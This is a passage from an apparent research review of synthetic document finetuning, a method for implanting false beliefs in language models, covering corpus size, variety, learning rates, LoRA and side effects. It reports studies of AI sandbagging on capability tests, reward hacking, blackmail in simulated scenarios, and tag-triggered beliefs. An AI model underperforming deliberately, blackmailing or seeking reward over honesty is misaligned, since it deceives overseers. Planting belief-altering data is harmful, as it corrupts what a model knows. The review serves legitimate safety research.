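Pulivarthi and colleagues added knowledge that the model lacked. An egregious claim also has to displace existing knowledge, and corrupted input may help less with that. Still, the method needs almost no extra resources and would be simple to test on a small synthetic corpus.

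### Why prediction loss is a poor guide to belief

Most of the pretraining results concern loss, and loss and belief can move in different directions. In a 500-token document about cakes, perhaps 10 tokens depend on the oven temperature, so the other 490 largely determine the loss. With many repeats, a model may memorise invented names and turns of phrase and get worse at predicting new documents, while also becoming more likely to answer 450°F.

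A model can also memorize a document without adopting the belief it is meant to implant. It can predict "450" from the exact words that come before it, without connecting the figure to baking in general, and its loss on that document will be close to zero. Belief tests use different wording in their questions about cakes, and the stricter tests also present the true answer. The training text never requires the model to choose between the true answer and the false one.

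*Where is the answer?* (2024) offers a similar explanation for what it calls the "perplexity curse", in which models predict documents well but struggle to answer questions about them. (Perplexity is a measure of loss with a minimum of 1.) It suggests that this happens because each fact appears in a single format and the model relies too heavily on the exact preceding tokens. Synthetic documents largely avoid the single-format problem, but training on a few of them for many epochs could bring back the reliance on exact preceding tokens.

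*Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) compared models that had all reached minimal perplexity on their training documents. Those trained for more epochs or with larger weight adjustments usually answered questions better, as long as the adjustments were not too large. So recall can keep improving after the loss on the documents has reached its minimum. The same training also made the models forget more of what they already knew.

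Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the clearest example of loss getting worse while behaviour improves. They trained models on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning and, like Slocum and colleagues, fixed the number of steps. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on three sets of hard mathematics and science questions after one epoch over 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 epochs over 1,600. Its loss on held-out examples rose substantially over the same range, so choosing the number of epochs by that loss would have selected one of the worst models.

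Much of this gain came from the model learning to finish its responses. It finished only 24% of them after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished response has no final answer to mark. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already had. That is closer to Apollo's problem of getting a model to use a fact it can recall than to overturning a model's belief in basic physics, so the result does not imply that 32 epochs would help implant an egregious claim.

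In the larger runs of Yang and colleagues, synthetic text improved behaviour but barely changed loss. With a trillion training tokens, it lowered the smaller model's perplexity on one collection of web text only from 4.51 to 4.49, but raised its average accuracy on questions by 0.8 points, about half the gain from using far more unique real text.

For implanted beliefs, running the belief tests after each epoch is a better way to choose the number of epochs than watching the loss. Kopiczko and colleagues found one training measure that tracked performance, the share of training tokens that the model predicts correctly. Gains levelled off once this share approached 100%, at around 16 to 32 epochs for Olmo3-7B. Further epochs did not harm Olmo3-7B, but the smaller Qwen3-4B's average score peaked at 29% after 8 epochs and fell to 12% after 128.

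## What variety among the documents adds

Two documents can use different words and still teach a model nearly the same thing. In the standard pipeline, every document derives from the same universe context, and several documents written from one idea may differ only in phrasing. A corpus of 40,000 documents can therefore teach a model far fewer than 40,000 different things about the claim.

The 33,000 ideas in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* would produce about 180,000 documents, at an average of 5.5 documents per idea. Even the number of ideas overstates the variety, because document types such as blog posts and academic papers probably recur for many of the key facts.

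Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household. Their usual correction can be adapted to documents that share a generation prompt, the instruction from which the model writes a document:

independent documents = total documents ÷ [1 + (documents per prompt − 1) × r]

Here r is the similarity between two documents from the same prompt, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, 40,000 documents from 20,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 36,000 independent ones, and 40,000 documents from 200 prompts would be equivalent to about 1,900. The formula ignores similarities between documents from different prompts, which would lower both figures.

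### Names and phrases that recur

Language models asked for many different documents tend to reuse the same names and phrases, which is a form of mode collapse. Apollo Research found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" across its synthetic data. Apollo added a section to its prompts listing names, phrases and other patterns to avoid. It also had success putting randomly generated names into the prompts. Random names are probably the more reliable remedy for repeated names, since a model told to avoid "Sarah Chen" can overuse another common name instead.

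Repeated names may do little to weaken the implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues replaced the fictional people and institutions in their documents with famous ones or other believable fictional ones, or removed them. None of these changes affected belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered some scores, though, particularly on the context comparison, where the universe contexts are highly technical. The greater concern is that a model that reuses names may also reuse scenarios and arguments, which random names would not fix.

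Repeated wording can also reveal an implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues found that words expressing surprise were much more common in their synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. When they asked finetuned models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim. If the claim needs to stay hidden, the researchers advise making sure that the documents do not describe it as surprising.

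### Three tests of how far a belief spreads

Variety among the documents could matter more for whether a model uses a claim than for whether it repeats it, so Slocum and colleagues measured both. They tested generality with three kinds of indirectly related tasks.

In downstream tasks, such as writing the smart-oven software, the model works with tools and realistic requirements. Questions about causal implications, such as the one on bakery safety, are about a consequence of the claim but don't mention the claim itself. Fermi estimates are rough calculations of a quantity that would be different if the claim were true. For instance, bakeries' maintenance spending depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

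Fermi estimates are probably the noisiest of the three, because a maintenance budget also depends on wages, the number of ovens and other assumptions unrelated to the claim.

In the standard run, the finetuned models used most implanted claims consistently in downstream tasks, though not the egregious ones. Some beliefs also affected judgments about distantly related subjects. For example, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

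### From one prompt to 20,000

To study variety separately from quantity, Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed the number of generation prompts. They did this for all 24 claims, whereas they had varied corpus size for six.

| Generation prompts | Documents per prompt | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | Paraphrases of the universe context |
| 10 | 4,000 | Synthetic documents |
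| 200 | 200 | Synthetic documents |
| 2,000 | 20 | Synthetic documents |
| 20,000 | 2 | Synthetic documents |

Using more prompts greatly improved scores on all three generality tests but made little difference to the open-ended test, the multiple-choice test or the context comparison. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases can therefore give 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes about as reliably as one trained on varied documents, but it is much less likely to use that figure when it programs an oven.

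The step from 1 prompt to 10 changes the kind of text as well as the number of prompts, so variety may not account for all of the improvement there. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic documents worked better than an equal number of tokens of plain explanatory text supporting the same claim, which suggests that the form of the text also matters. The kind of text stays the same in the steps from 10 prompts to 20,000.

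Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the claim broadly into its existing knowledge. A simpler explanation is that diverse documents cover more topics, so the model may have been trained on something close to the test question. Among 20,000 prompts about cakes and hot ovens, for example, some will probably concern bakery safety or worn-out equipment. This explanation fits Apollo's finding that, in some of its experiments, models recalled the implanted information much better during a task when the documents were closer in content to that task. In Apollo's example, a document saying that EU regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect on a model that is rewriting a TypeScript program, so the documents should discuss rewriting TypeScript services.

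The coverage explanation predicts that removing every document about equipment from a varied corpus would worsen the maintenance estimate, while the broad integration explanation predicts little change. If coverage is right, someone who knows how a model will be used could write documents for that use and worry less about variety in general.

The experiment also helps explain the earlier results on corpus size. Scores on the context comparison rose with the number of documents but hardly changed with the number of prompts, so the rise probably came mostly from more training on the claim and less from the wider range of situations in a larger corpus.

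The compute-controlled runs are harder to reconcile with it. In those runs, cutting the corpus to 2,000 documents and repeating them weakened belief in egregious claims even on direct questions. This may be because a model can memorise a document it sees 20 times, whereas it sees each of 40,000 differently worded paraphrases only once. Averaging over all 24 claims could also hide a loss limited to the egregious ones.

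Those runs used only the three direct tests, so it is unknown whether 2,000 repeated documents are enough for a model to apply a plausible claim in unfamiliar tasks. A small corpus can still be varied. If each of the 2,000 documents has its own prompt, the corpus has as many prompts as the second most varied one in the table. Ideas are much shorter than documents, so a researcher with a fixed budget can usually afford a new idea for each document.

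### Paraphrases at one million tokens

Wang and colleagues had already compared paraphrases with documents, and their result seems at first to count against variety. They trained one model on a million tokens of reworded universe contexts and another on a million tokens of revised synthetic documents. On the context comparison, the two performed comparably. (Elsewhere in the post they call the paraphrases "only slightly worse".)

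This agrees with the later experiment, in which variety also had little effect on the context comparison. Wang and colleagues did not test their models on downstream tasks or Fermi estimates, the tests on which Slocum and colleagues found the large differences.

Paraphrases may even have an advantage on the context comparison, because that test shows the model the universe context, and training on paraphrases repeats the same account many times. Paraphrases are also likely to be consistent with the universe context, and Wang and colleagues consider this consistency crucial. Slocum and colleagues revised low-quality documents with different aims and found that making them more consistent and more direct in supporting the claim improved belief substantially, while making them more realistic mattered much less. Variety can reduce consistency, because the model writing the documents has more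 chances to revert to the true fact when the situation is unusual.

A million tokens is also a small amount, about 2,000 standard documents. Paraphrases could work as well as documents at that size but less well at larger sizes, as they did in earlier work on teaching models new facts.

### EntiGraph

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, wanted to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. Training Llama 3 8B directly on these texts made it worse at answering questions about them, so they developed EntiGraph, which generates varied text from a small source.

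EntiGraph first has a language model list the entities in a source document, such as people, places and concepts. It then asks the model to describe how two or three of them are related in that document. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of entities. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, each of which gives a different prompt. The variety comes from these combinations, so it does not depend on the model's ability to produce something new each time.

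GPT-4 Turbo generated 455 million tokens of synthetic text, 350 times the length of the source. Training on this corpus raised Llama's accuracy on 4,609 four-option questions from 39.49% to 56.22%. In training runs on smaller samples of the corpus, accuracy grew log-linearly with the amount of synthetic text. GPT-4 scored 51.30% without access to the source texts, so Llama's score cannot come solely from knowledge GPT-4 already had.

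For comparison, they repeatedly reworded the source texts with three fixed prompts. Accuracy grew more slowly and was clearly behind EntiGraph's at 38 million tokens, where they stopped, so it is unknown how accurate rewording would have been at 455 million. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that includes this work, attributes EntiGraph's advantage to the diversity it enforces by combining entities.

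### Why accuracy would eventually level off

EntiGraph adds no facts to the source, so it may seem odd that it helps at all. Yang, Band and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model, in which knowledge is a network of V entities. The source states a relation from one entity to another with probability p, and a language model knows only the relations it has read. Each synthetic document then works as follows:

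1. Pick two entities, x and y, at random.
2. Look for a chain of relations in the source that leads from x to y.
3. If there is one, write a document that relates x to every entity along the chain, including y. If there is none, the model learns nothing.

Suppose one passage links oven temperature to wear and another links wear to maintenance costs. A document about temperature and costs then states a connection that the source only implied. The share of all possible relations that the language model knows after t documents is approximately:

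accuracy = p + C × [1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a(k))^t]

C is the share of relations that a chain can supply. The sum runs over groups of relations that are learned at different speeds. Group k contains the relations that appear in the chains of k different pairs. μ(k) is the group's share of the total, and a(k) is the chance that one document teaches a given relation in the group. In the simplified model, a(k) = k ÷ [V × (V − 1)].

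With 100 entities, there are 9,900 ordered pairs. After 990 documents, the model has a 63% chance of having learned a relation that appears in 10 chains, but a 10% chance of having learned one that appears only in its own chain. The latter needs 9,900 documents to reach 63%. Early documents therefore teach the model many new relations, while later ones mostly repeat those it has already learned.

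Accuracy eventually levels off because some pairs of entities have no chain of relations connecting them. If each entity has λ outgoing relations on average, then in a large network C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)). For λ = 3, ρ is about 0.06 and C is about 0.88, so the model cannot learn roughly a tenth of the relations, however many documents it reads.

In the formula, accuracy grows quickly, then more slowly, then plateaus. The formula closely fits the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens, but this is fairly weak support, because a sum of exponentials can fit many curves that gradually flatten. The model also does not specifically predict log-linear growth in the middle phase, since the proof allows other curves that rise ever more slowly. The researchers chose the logarithm partly because it matched their experiments.

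The model is more useful for understanding how general an implanted belief becomes than how well it resists contrary evidence. A universe context has a limited number of implications, and once the documents have covered them, further documents can only repeat them. In the model, reading a relation once is enough to learn it. But an implanted belief has to displace something the language model has already learned, so repeating the claim can still strengthen the belief even when the documents add no new implications.

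### Different topics, different styles

Later work found that adding more EntiGraph text also eventually stops helping, at least when a different model writes it. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million synthetic tokens about the same collection of texts. They compared EntiGraph, plain rewording, the varied study texts of Lin and colleagues, and generated questions and answers. The gains from each method levelled off, even when the much larger Llama 3.1 70B wrote the text.

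Han and colleagues suspect that reworded documents and study texts vary in style but keep returning to similar topics, while EntiGraph documents cover more topics in a similar style. However, combining all three barely improved on using the study texts alone.

Two other changes restored log-linear growth up to 700 million tokens. Mixing study texts with equal amounts of questions and answers brought accuracy to 67.0%, compared with 65.3% for an untrained model that could look up passages in the source. Adding an instruction to focus each study text on one question raised accuracy to 68.2%. That instruction made the documents more diverse in wording and meaning, and would be easy to add to a pipeline for implanting beliefs.

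Questions and answers helped even when they came from an unrelated set of medical documents, so variety does not explain the whole gain from them. The result suggests that they partly taught the model how to recall facts when asked. All of these experiments taught information that was new to the model. They give reasons to expect a plateau in a uniform corpus, but they do not show how many documents it would take for an implanted belief to reach it.

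By 2026, variety was an explicit aim in much of this work. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) lists common practices, including varying the document types, scenarios, framings and ideas while keeping the content consistent. Researchers who curate training data in general also emphasise removing duplicates. A duplicate filter would catch two nearly identical texts but could easily miss two differently worded columns that make the same point about pale sponge cakes.

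### When documents change answers but not behaviour

Documents can also fail to affect behaviour. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes models finetuned on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to directly related questions, but did not change their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in downstream tasks.

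This resembles the result of training on paraphrases. A lack of variety could be the cause, but the subject matter is also different. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F has an obvious number to enter when programming an oven. A belief about factory farming affects a task only if the model also draws a conclusion about what to value or do, and that conclusion may not appear in documents that state facts.

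The same study also trained models on conversations in which the speaker expressed liberal or conservative views. The effect of this training weakened as questions moved further from the original topics, but it extended to a downstream task measuring gender bias. The study concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts. The conversations and the documents covered different subjects, so the difference in format may not be the only reason.

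*Shallow Beliefs* reports another failure, with a much larger corpus. Its documents present reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix those flaws. The documents were meant to stop a model that learns to cheat on tasks from becoming misaligned more generally, but they did not. The corpus had ten times as many tokens as the standard run and came from the same generation process, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the failure.

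In such cases, what the documents say about behaviour may matter more than how many situations they cover. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites earlier findings that training generalises better when the texts link specific behaviour to the value behind it, and that examples explaining why a response is appropriate work better than examples that only show the response.

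## Training settings that shift the results, and the side effects of more training

Documents affect a model only by changing its weights during training, and researchers choose how large those changes are and which weights can change. Two teams can therefore train on the same documents and get beliefs of different strength. Published training settings vary so much that a document count means little without the other settings.

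| Recipe | Documents | Tokens | Epochs | Learning rate | LoRA rank | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | usually 40,000 | – | 1 | 1×10⁻⁵ | 64 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Slocum and colleagues | 40,000 | 20 million | 1 | – | 64 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Apollo Research | 9,600 | 20.5 million | 1 | 3.5×10⁻⁵ at its peak | 32 | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b |
| *Propensities Please* | 1,000 | 2 million | 1 | 5×10⁻⁴ | 32 | Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.1, gpt-oss-120b |
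| Sutradhar and Roger, single-claim models | 10,000 | about 4 million | 1 | – | – | Qwen3-8B |

The token count in the last row is an estimate based on the document lengths Sutradhar and Roger asked for (110, 280 and 520 words). Apollo's row is for its single-epoch run, although three epochs often worked better.

Compared with Wang and colleagues' usual recipe, *Propensities Please* uses a fortieth as many documents and fifty times the learning rate. In contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a large corpus of 164,470 documents and about 90 million tokens. Its universe context has 11 key facts, so each fact gets about 8 million tokens, compared with 1 to 2 million in *Propensities Please*.

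### Learning rate

The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. With AdamW, the training algorithm that Apollo uses, a step typically moves each trained weight by no more than about the learning rate. This gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move during a whole run:

maximum movement ≈ number of steps × average learning rate

Apollo trains on 9,600 documents in batches of 8, which takes 1,200 steps. Its learning rate climbs to the peak over the first 300 steps and then decays, so the average is about half the peak and the maximum movement is about 0.021. *Propensities Please* trains for only 50 steps, but at a constant learning rate of 5×10⁻⁴, so its maximum movement is 0.025 if its training algorithm behaves similarly.

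The two recipes therefore let the weights move almost the same total distance, even though one has nearly ten times as many documents. Each document in the smaller corpus can move the weights about 11 times as far. This may be why 1,000 documents were enough to take models from typically answering none of the open questions about the new facts correctly to answering more than 80%. The calculation is only a guide, because successive training steps can partly cancel each other out.

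A higher learning rate can also make a belief appear where researchers don't want it. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model to believe a false claim only when a tag in the prompt stated it. They tried learning rates of 6×10⁻⁵, 1.2×10⁻⁴ and 2.4×10⁻⁴. When the tag stated the claim, all three rates produced the same level of belief within 64 steps. Without the tag, only the lowest rate kept belief at the original model's level.

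Some claims can be implanted with very little training. In one experiment, *Propensities Please* taught Kimi K2.6 that a set of ordinary data-analysis questions was really a test for dangerous capabilities, and that a model answering more than half of them correctly would lose some of its abilities. The corpus had 220,000 tokens and the learning rate was 5.5×10⁻⁵, each about a ninth of its usual value. Accuracy on open questions about the claim rose from 33% to 100%. The model had instructions to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, and the share of questions it deliberately got wrong rose from 43% to 96%.

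220,000 tokens is well below the 1 million to 5 million at which beliefs usually emerged in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. But the test used fictional material, so the model had no earlier knowledge to overcome, and the prompt included much of the claim. The result is no reason to expect that 220,000 tokens would convince a model that gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

### LoRA rank and full finetuning

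LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two smaller matrices, A and B:

new weights = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

Here r is the rank and α is a fixed scaling number. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it has 64 million weights. At rank 64, A and B together have about 1 million, or 1.6% as many. At rank 1 they have 16,000, or 0.025%.

The scaling also makes learning rates from different papers hard to compare. Wang and colleagues set α to 128 at rank 64, so LoRA doubles the product before adding it. In *Propensities Please*, α and the rank are both 32, so LoRA adds the product unchanged.

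Slocum and colleagues tested how small the added matrices can be. After one epoch on 40,000 documents, the implanted beliefs were much weaker in a rank-1 model than in a rank-64 model. After ten epochs on the same documents, they were strong in the rank-1 model too. So even a very small change to the weights can implant a belief, but it takes many more steps, about 50,000 instead of 5,000 at 8 documents per batch.

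Someone who had trained only a rank-1 model for one epoch might have concluded that 40,000 documents were too few. A higher learning rate might also have helped the rank-1 model, and would have taken much less compute than nine more epochs.

Full finetuning adjusts all the original weights. Wang and colleagues found that it implanted beliefs in egregious claims more strongly than LoRA did in Llama 3.3 70B. They call it a Pareto improvement, meaning it was better on some measures and worse on none.

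Part of this advantage may come from the LoRA settings. The LoRA learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ is the lowest in the table of recipes, and extra epochs kept strengthening belief, so the LoRA models had probably not finished learning from the documents. A higher rate might have narrowed the gap. Full finetuning needs far more memory than LoRA, which is a practical reason to use LoRA even if each document has less effect.

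The strength of the implanted belief also depends on which tokens the model learns to predict. When Slocum and colleagues used synthetic chats instead of documents, training only on the assistant's replies produced weaker belief, but training on the user's messages as well worked as well as training on documents. Counting tokens the model never learns to predict can therefore overstate how much training it received.

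### Many claims in one corpus

Training a separate model for each of hundreds of claims is expensive. Sutradhar and Roger trained single models on up to 10,000 claims, with 100 documents per claim.

| Claims | Documents | Steps | Belief in claims the model had not trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 | about 76%, from the trend |
| 4,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | about 82%, from the trend |
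| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 86%, measured |

The first two scores are interpolations along a log-linear trend from 65% at 100 claims to 86% at 10,000.

The score measures how readily these models accept whatever claim is in the tag before each document. Because the tag supplies the claim, the models have little need to remember it, so they do not hold 10,000 implanted beliefs in the ordinary sense.

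The learning-rate experiment supports this. At 6×10⁻⁵, the rate chosen for the main model, training mainly taught the model to trust the tag and did not raise belief in false claims when the tag was absent.

The main model's corpus also differs from an ordinary one. It covers 1,025 claims, with about 485 documents each. Some documents support true claims, so that the model does not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Chats make up 5.6% of the training examples, including ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim in the tag. These teach the model to answer normally when the tag has nothing to do with the question.

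Sutradhar and Roger compared this model with 25 of their single-claim models. On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the many-claim model did nearly as well for every category except events after the cutoff. It also saves a great deal of training, but the single-claim models did better on questions that assumed the true fact and were more likely to maintain the false claim when a user pushed back.

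Slocum and colleagues ran an experiment closer to ordinary SDF with many claims, implanting 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 40,000 documents per claim, or 1.6 million in total, and left out the web pages to save compute. They then trained probes on the model's internal activity to tell false statements from true ones. The probes missed all five false claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

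Models often treat claims about events after their training cutoff as plausible even before training on the synthetic documents, so the three claims about earlier events are better evidence that a claim can be implanted alongside 39 others. But the experiment was designed to test probes, and it does not show whether each belief was weaker than it would have been if implanted alone.

### Salience

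Slocum and colleagues give an example of salience. They finetuned a model on documents with a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval. The model then mentioned Relyvrio when a user asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy.

This happens because almost every training document is about the claim, so a model predicts the documents better if it gives the subject a high probability in every context. Reducing the corpus from 40,000 documents to 8,000 made the subject much less salient, but it also weakened belief. A researcher who changes only the number of documents has to accept either weaker belief or a more salient subject.

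The web pages and the tag in Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe both reduce salience. The web pages help because a model that predicts the subject everywhere will predict their text badly. The tag helps because the model can learn to associate the subject with it, and users never type it.

The tag and web pages together greatly reduced unwanted mentions without weakening belief much, though the finetuned models still mentioned the subject somewhat more than the original model did. They also made it much harder for a model to name the implanted claim when told that it had recently learned something false. Models trained without the tag and web pages sometimes named the claim, but they did so about as often when told that they had learned something true, so they were probably naming whatever came to mind most easily, without recognising it as false.

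Both parts of the method contribute. Leaving out the web pages made the subject more salient, and training the model to predict the tag weakened belief, particularly on the context comparison and questions about causal implications. Slocum and colleagues also tried a penalty for changing the model's predictions on web pages. With a very large weight, the penalty reduced salience in a small Qwen 3 model, but it worked less well than the tag.

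Extra web pages can also make a smaller corpus more useful. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of synthetic documents at 8,000 in Qwen3-1.7B, adding more web pages reduced salience in the model's internal activity while preserving belief. Training on the extra pages takes more compute, however.

Some researchers want a claim to be salient. For this purpose, Apollo left out the tag and also tried putting the prompts from its tests at the beginning of the training documents. Adding the prompts was its most effective way to get models to use the information, but some models then wrote text that resembled pretraining documents and became much worse at chatting. Apollo has largely stopped adding them.

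Salience can also distort an experiment. The documents in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describe models that add a special symbol to their answers when they believe they are being tested. The model trained on these documents used the symbol, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested and whether to add it. The researchers needed two further stages of training to suppress this reasoning.

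In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, an early version of OpenAI's o3 broke explicit promises much less often after finetuning on synthetic documents, whichever of two claims the documents supported. The rate fell to 40% in a copy trained on documents stating that its grader, the program that scores its work, rewards finishing the task. It fell to 24% in a copy trained on documents stating that the grader rewards honesty. The researchers suspect that both sets of documents made honesty and promises more salient.

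Comparing the two finetuned copies with each other removes much of the effect they share and leaves the 16-point difference between the two beliefs. Comparing each copy only with the original model would have suggested that either belief makes the model more honest.

### Capability loss

Wang and colleagues found in benchmarks that finetuning had little effect on the general abilities of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini did much worse after finetuning, which they attribute to the chat format that OpenAI's service required. Apollo also saw scores fall on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

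Finetuning can damage a model without lowering its benchmark scores. *Propensities Please* found that finetuned models often reasoned much more briefly before acting in alignment tests, or stopped reasoning altogether. Yet their scores on IFEval, MMLU-Pro and a set of hard science questions usually did not change significantly.

Using fewer documents would probably not prevent the loss of reasoning, which began early in training, long before the models had learned the facts. It occurred with every learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and LoRA rank that the researchers tried, with or without the tag, and even when they trained only on chats.

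Their solution was to add a correction after every second training step:

1. The model being trained answers some of the science questions.
2. The original model assigns probabilities to the same answers.
3. Training penalises differences between the two models' probabilities.

The correction contributed less than 1% of the total loss but was enough to preserve reasoning. However, when the researchers used the exact prompts of an alignment test as the questions for the correction, the model was less able to use the implanted fact in that test, though it could still recall it.

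The correction also did not protect all behaviour. One model, whose earlier training had made it seek reward, blackmailed someone in 36% of runs of a simulated scenario. The rate fell to 0% after SDF with corrections based on sales conversations, but was almost unchanged, at 35%, with corrections based on scenarios similar to the blackmail one. A fall in bad behaviour after SDF may therefore be a side effect of the training rather than an effect of the implanted belief.

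SDF can also make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real. They scored each model by taking the average probability it gave to "real" for the real things and subtracting the average for the fictional things, so 1 is perfect discrimination and 0 is none. Ordinary single-claim models lost much of the original model's ability to tell the two groups apart, while the many-claim model kept most of it. Scores on three capability benchmarks stayed within noise for all the models. Training on one false claim may make a model more likely to accept unrelated fictions as real.

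A small amount of later training on reasoning can sometimes repair the damage SDF does. Wang and colleagues finetuned their models on mathematical reasoning after implanting beliefs and found that the beliefs did not weaken. Further training is less suitable when researchers want to measure a model's existing tendencies, because it could change those too.

### Malformed output

Apollo often found that a finetuned model gave a normal answer and then continued with random tokens or text resembling a pretraining document. This happened in 2% to 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b and almost never with Kimi K2.5. Belief tests could easily miss the problem, since the normal part may already contain a clear answer.

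The likely cause is that synthetic documents lack the usual chat format, so the model gradually stops producing the marker that ends its turn. Apollo found that adding this marker to the documents was not enough to fix the problem. Sutradhar and Roger ended almost every training example with the marker and also included ordinary chats. Fewer than 4% of responses from their model, Qwen3-8B, were malformed at any of the three learning rates. Mixing in chats may therefore help, although Qwen3-8B may be less prone to the problem.

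## Why belief appears late for some claims and then levels off

With the same training settings and number of documents, one claim can score near the top of a test while another's score has barely begun to rise. A simple explanation is that each document adds a little evidence, and that the model starts out believing implausible claims less. Research on how models learn facts in pretraining partly supports this.

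### What one exposure to a fact does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the effect of single exposures. They continued the pretraining of partly trained versions of the open model OLMo, inserting passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. At every step they recorded the log-probability that the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences about each passage.

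The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then fell back as the model trained on other text. When a passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, the first exposure added the most and each later one added roughly the same amount. Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last exposure erased roughly 15% to 25% of the gain.

These gains can build up for a long time before they affect the model's answers. If every few exposures multiply the probability of a new answer by ten, it may go from 0.01% to 0.1% to 1% while the old answer stays at 90%. A model that gives its most likely answer will keep giving the old one until the new one becomes more likely, so steady learning can look like a sudden change.

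Chang and colleagues also infer a "learnability threshold". If a fact comes up so rarely that each gain fades before the next exposure, the model never learns it. For a repeated passage, they estimate that the gain would disappear after about 100 billion tokens of other text, or about 3 billion when the training batches were a sixteenth of the size. Synthetic document finetuning is far from this limit, because half the texts in the standard mix are about the claim and almost every batch of eight contains at least one. So forgetting between exposures can't explain why belief in egregious claims appears late.

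Wording matters as well as frequency. In *Physics of Language Models*, a series of experiments on invented biographies that began in 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models need to see a fact in varied wording to retrieve it reliably. Chang and colleagues found that a model forgot exact repeats of a passage faster than paraphrases, which may explain this. The exact repeats produced larger immediate gains, but about 1,000 steps after the last exposure the gains from both were similar.

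### When exposures do not add up

Later studies used similar biographies and found cases where learning stalls.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch. The models first learned which answers were common overall, then stopped improving for a while before learning facts about individuals. The pause was longer when the data described more people. During this pause, the models were developing the attention patterns that connect a name to the place in a sentence where the fact is needed. When the researchers supplied these patterns from a trained model, the pause disappeared. A model that has finished pretraining already has such patterns, so this delay should not recur in SDF.

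In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of threshold when they mixed biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and improved steadily only above 30%. At 20%, its accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, because a small model reduces its loss more by learning web text than by learning biographies until the biographies become frequent enough.

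So the effects of repeated exposure do not always accumulate. But those models had to store facts about 320,000 people, while an ordinary SDF run teaches one claim and its supporting details. A capacity threshold is more likely to matter when researchers implant thousands of claims in a small model, or when synthetic documents are a small part of the training mixture.

*What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to the idea of steady accumulation. Lu and Zhang trained models on invented biographies, showing each one between 1 and 256 times. When they mixed the biographies into web text, the models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. In their mathematical account, each exposure adds to the model's progress on a fact, and the model recalls the fact once its accumulated progress passes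 a threshold.

They used this account to study training with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise and add noise. If the noise weakens every exposure by the same factor, the recall curve should keep its shape, with each level of recall taking more exposures by a constant factor. The factor was nearly constant in web text, where the 4-bit model needed 1.44 times as many exposures to reach 30% recall, 1.52 times as many for 50% and 1.48 times as many for 70%. On biographies alone, it fell from 1.38 at 30% recall to 1.26 at 70%, so the account is only approximate.

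*LMEnt* (2025) finds that a fact's frequency alone does not determine when a model learns or forgets it, and suggests that when the fact first appears in training may matter too. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that one can predict when small models will learn a fact from how strongly single words, word pairs and triples in the training text favour the right answer. Recipes that put "350°F" next to "cake" give the true baking temperature the same kind of advantage before the model sees any synthetic documents.

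### Belief as prior plus evidence

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, −3 means about 5%, and −9 means about 1 in 8,000. A simple model of belief is:

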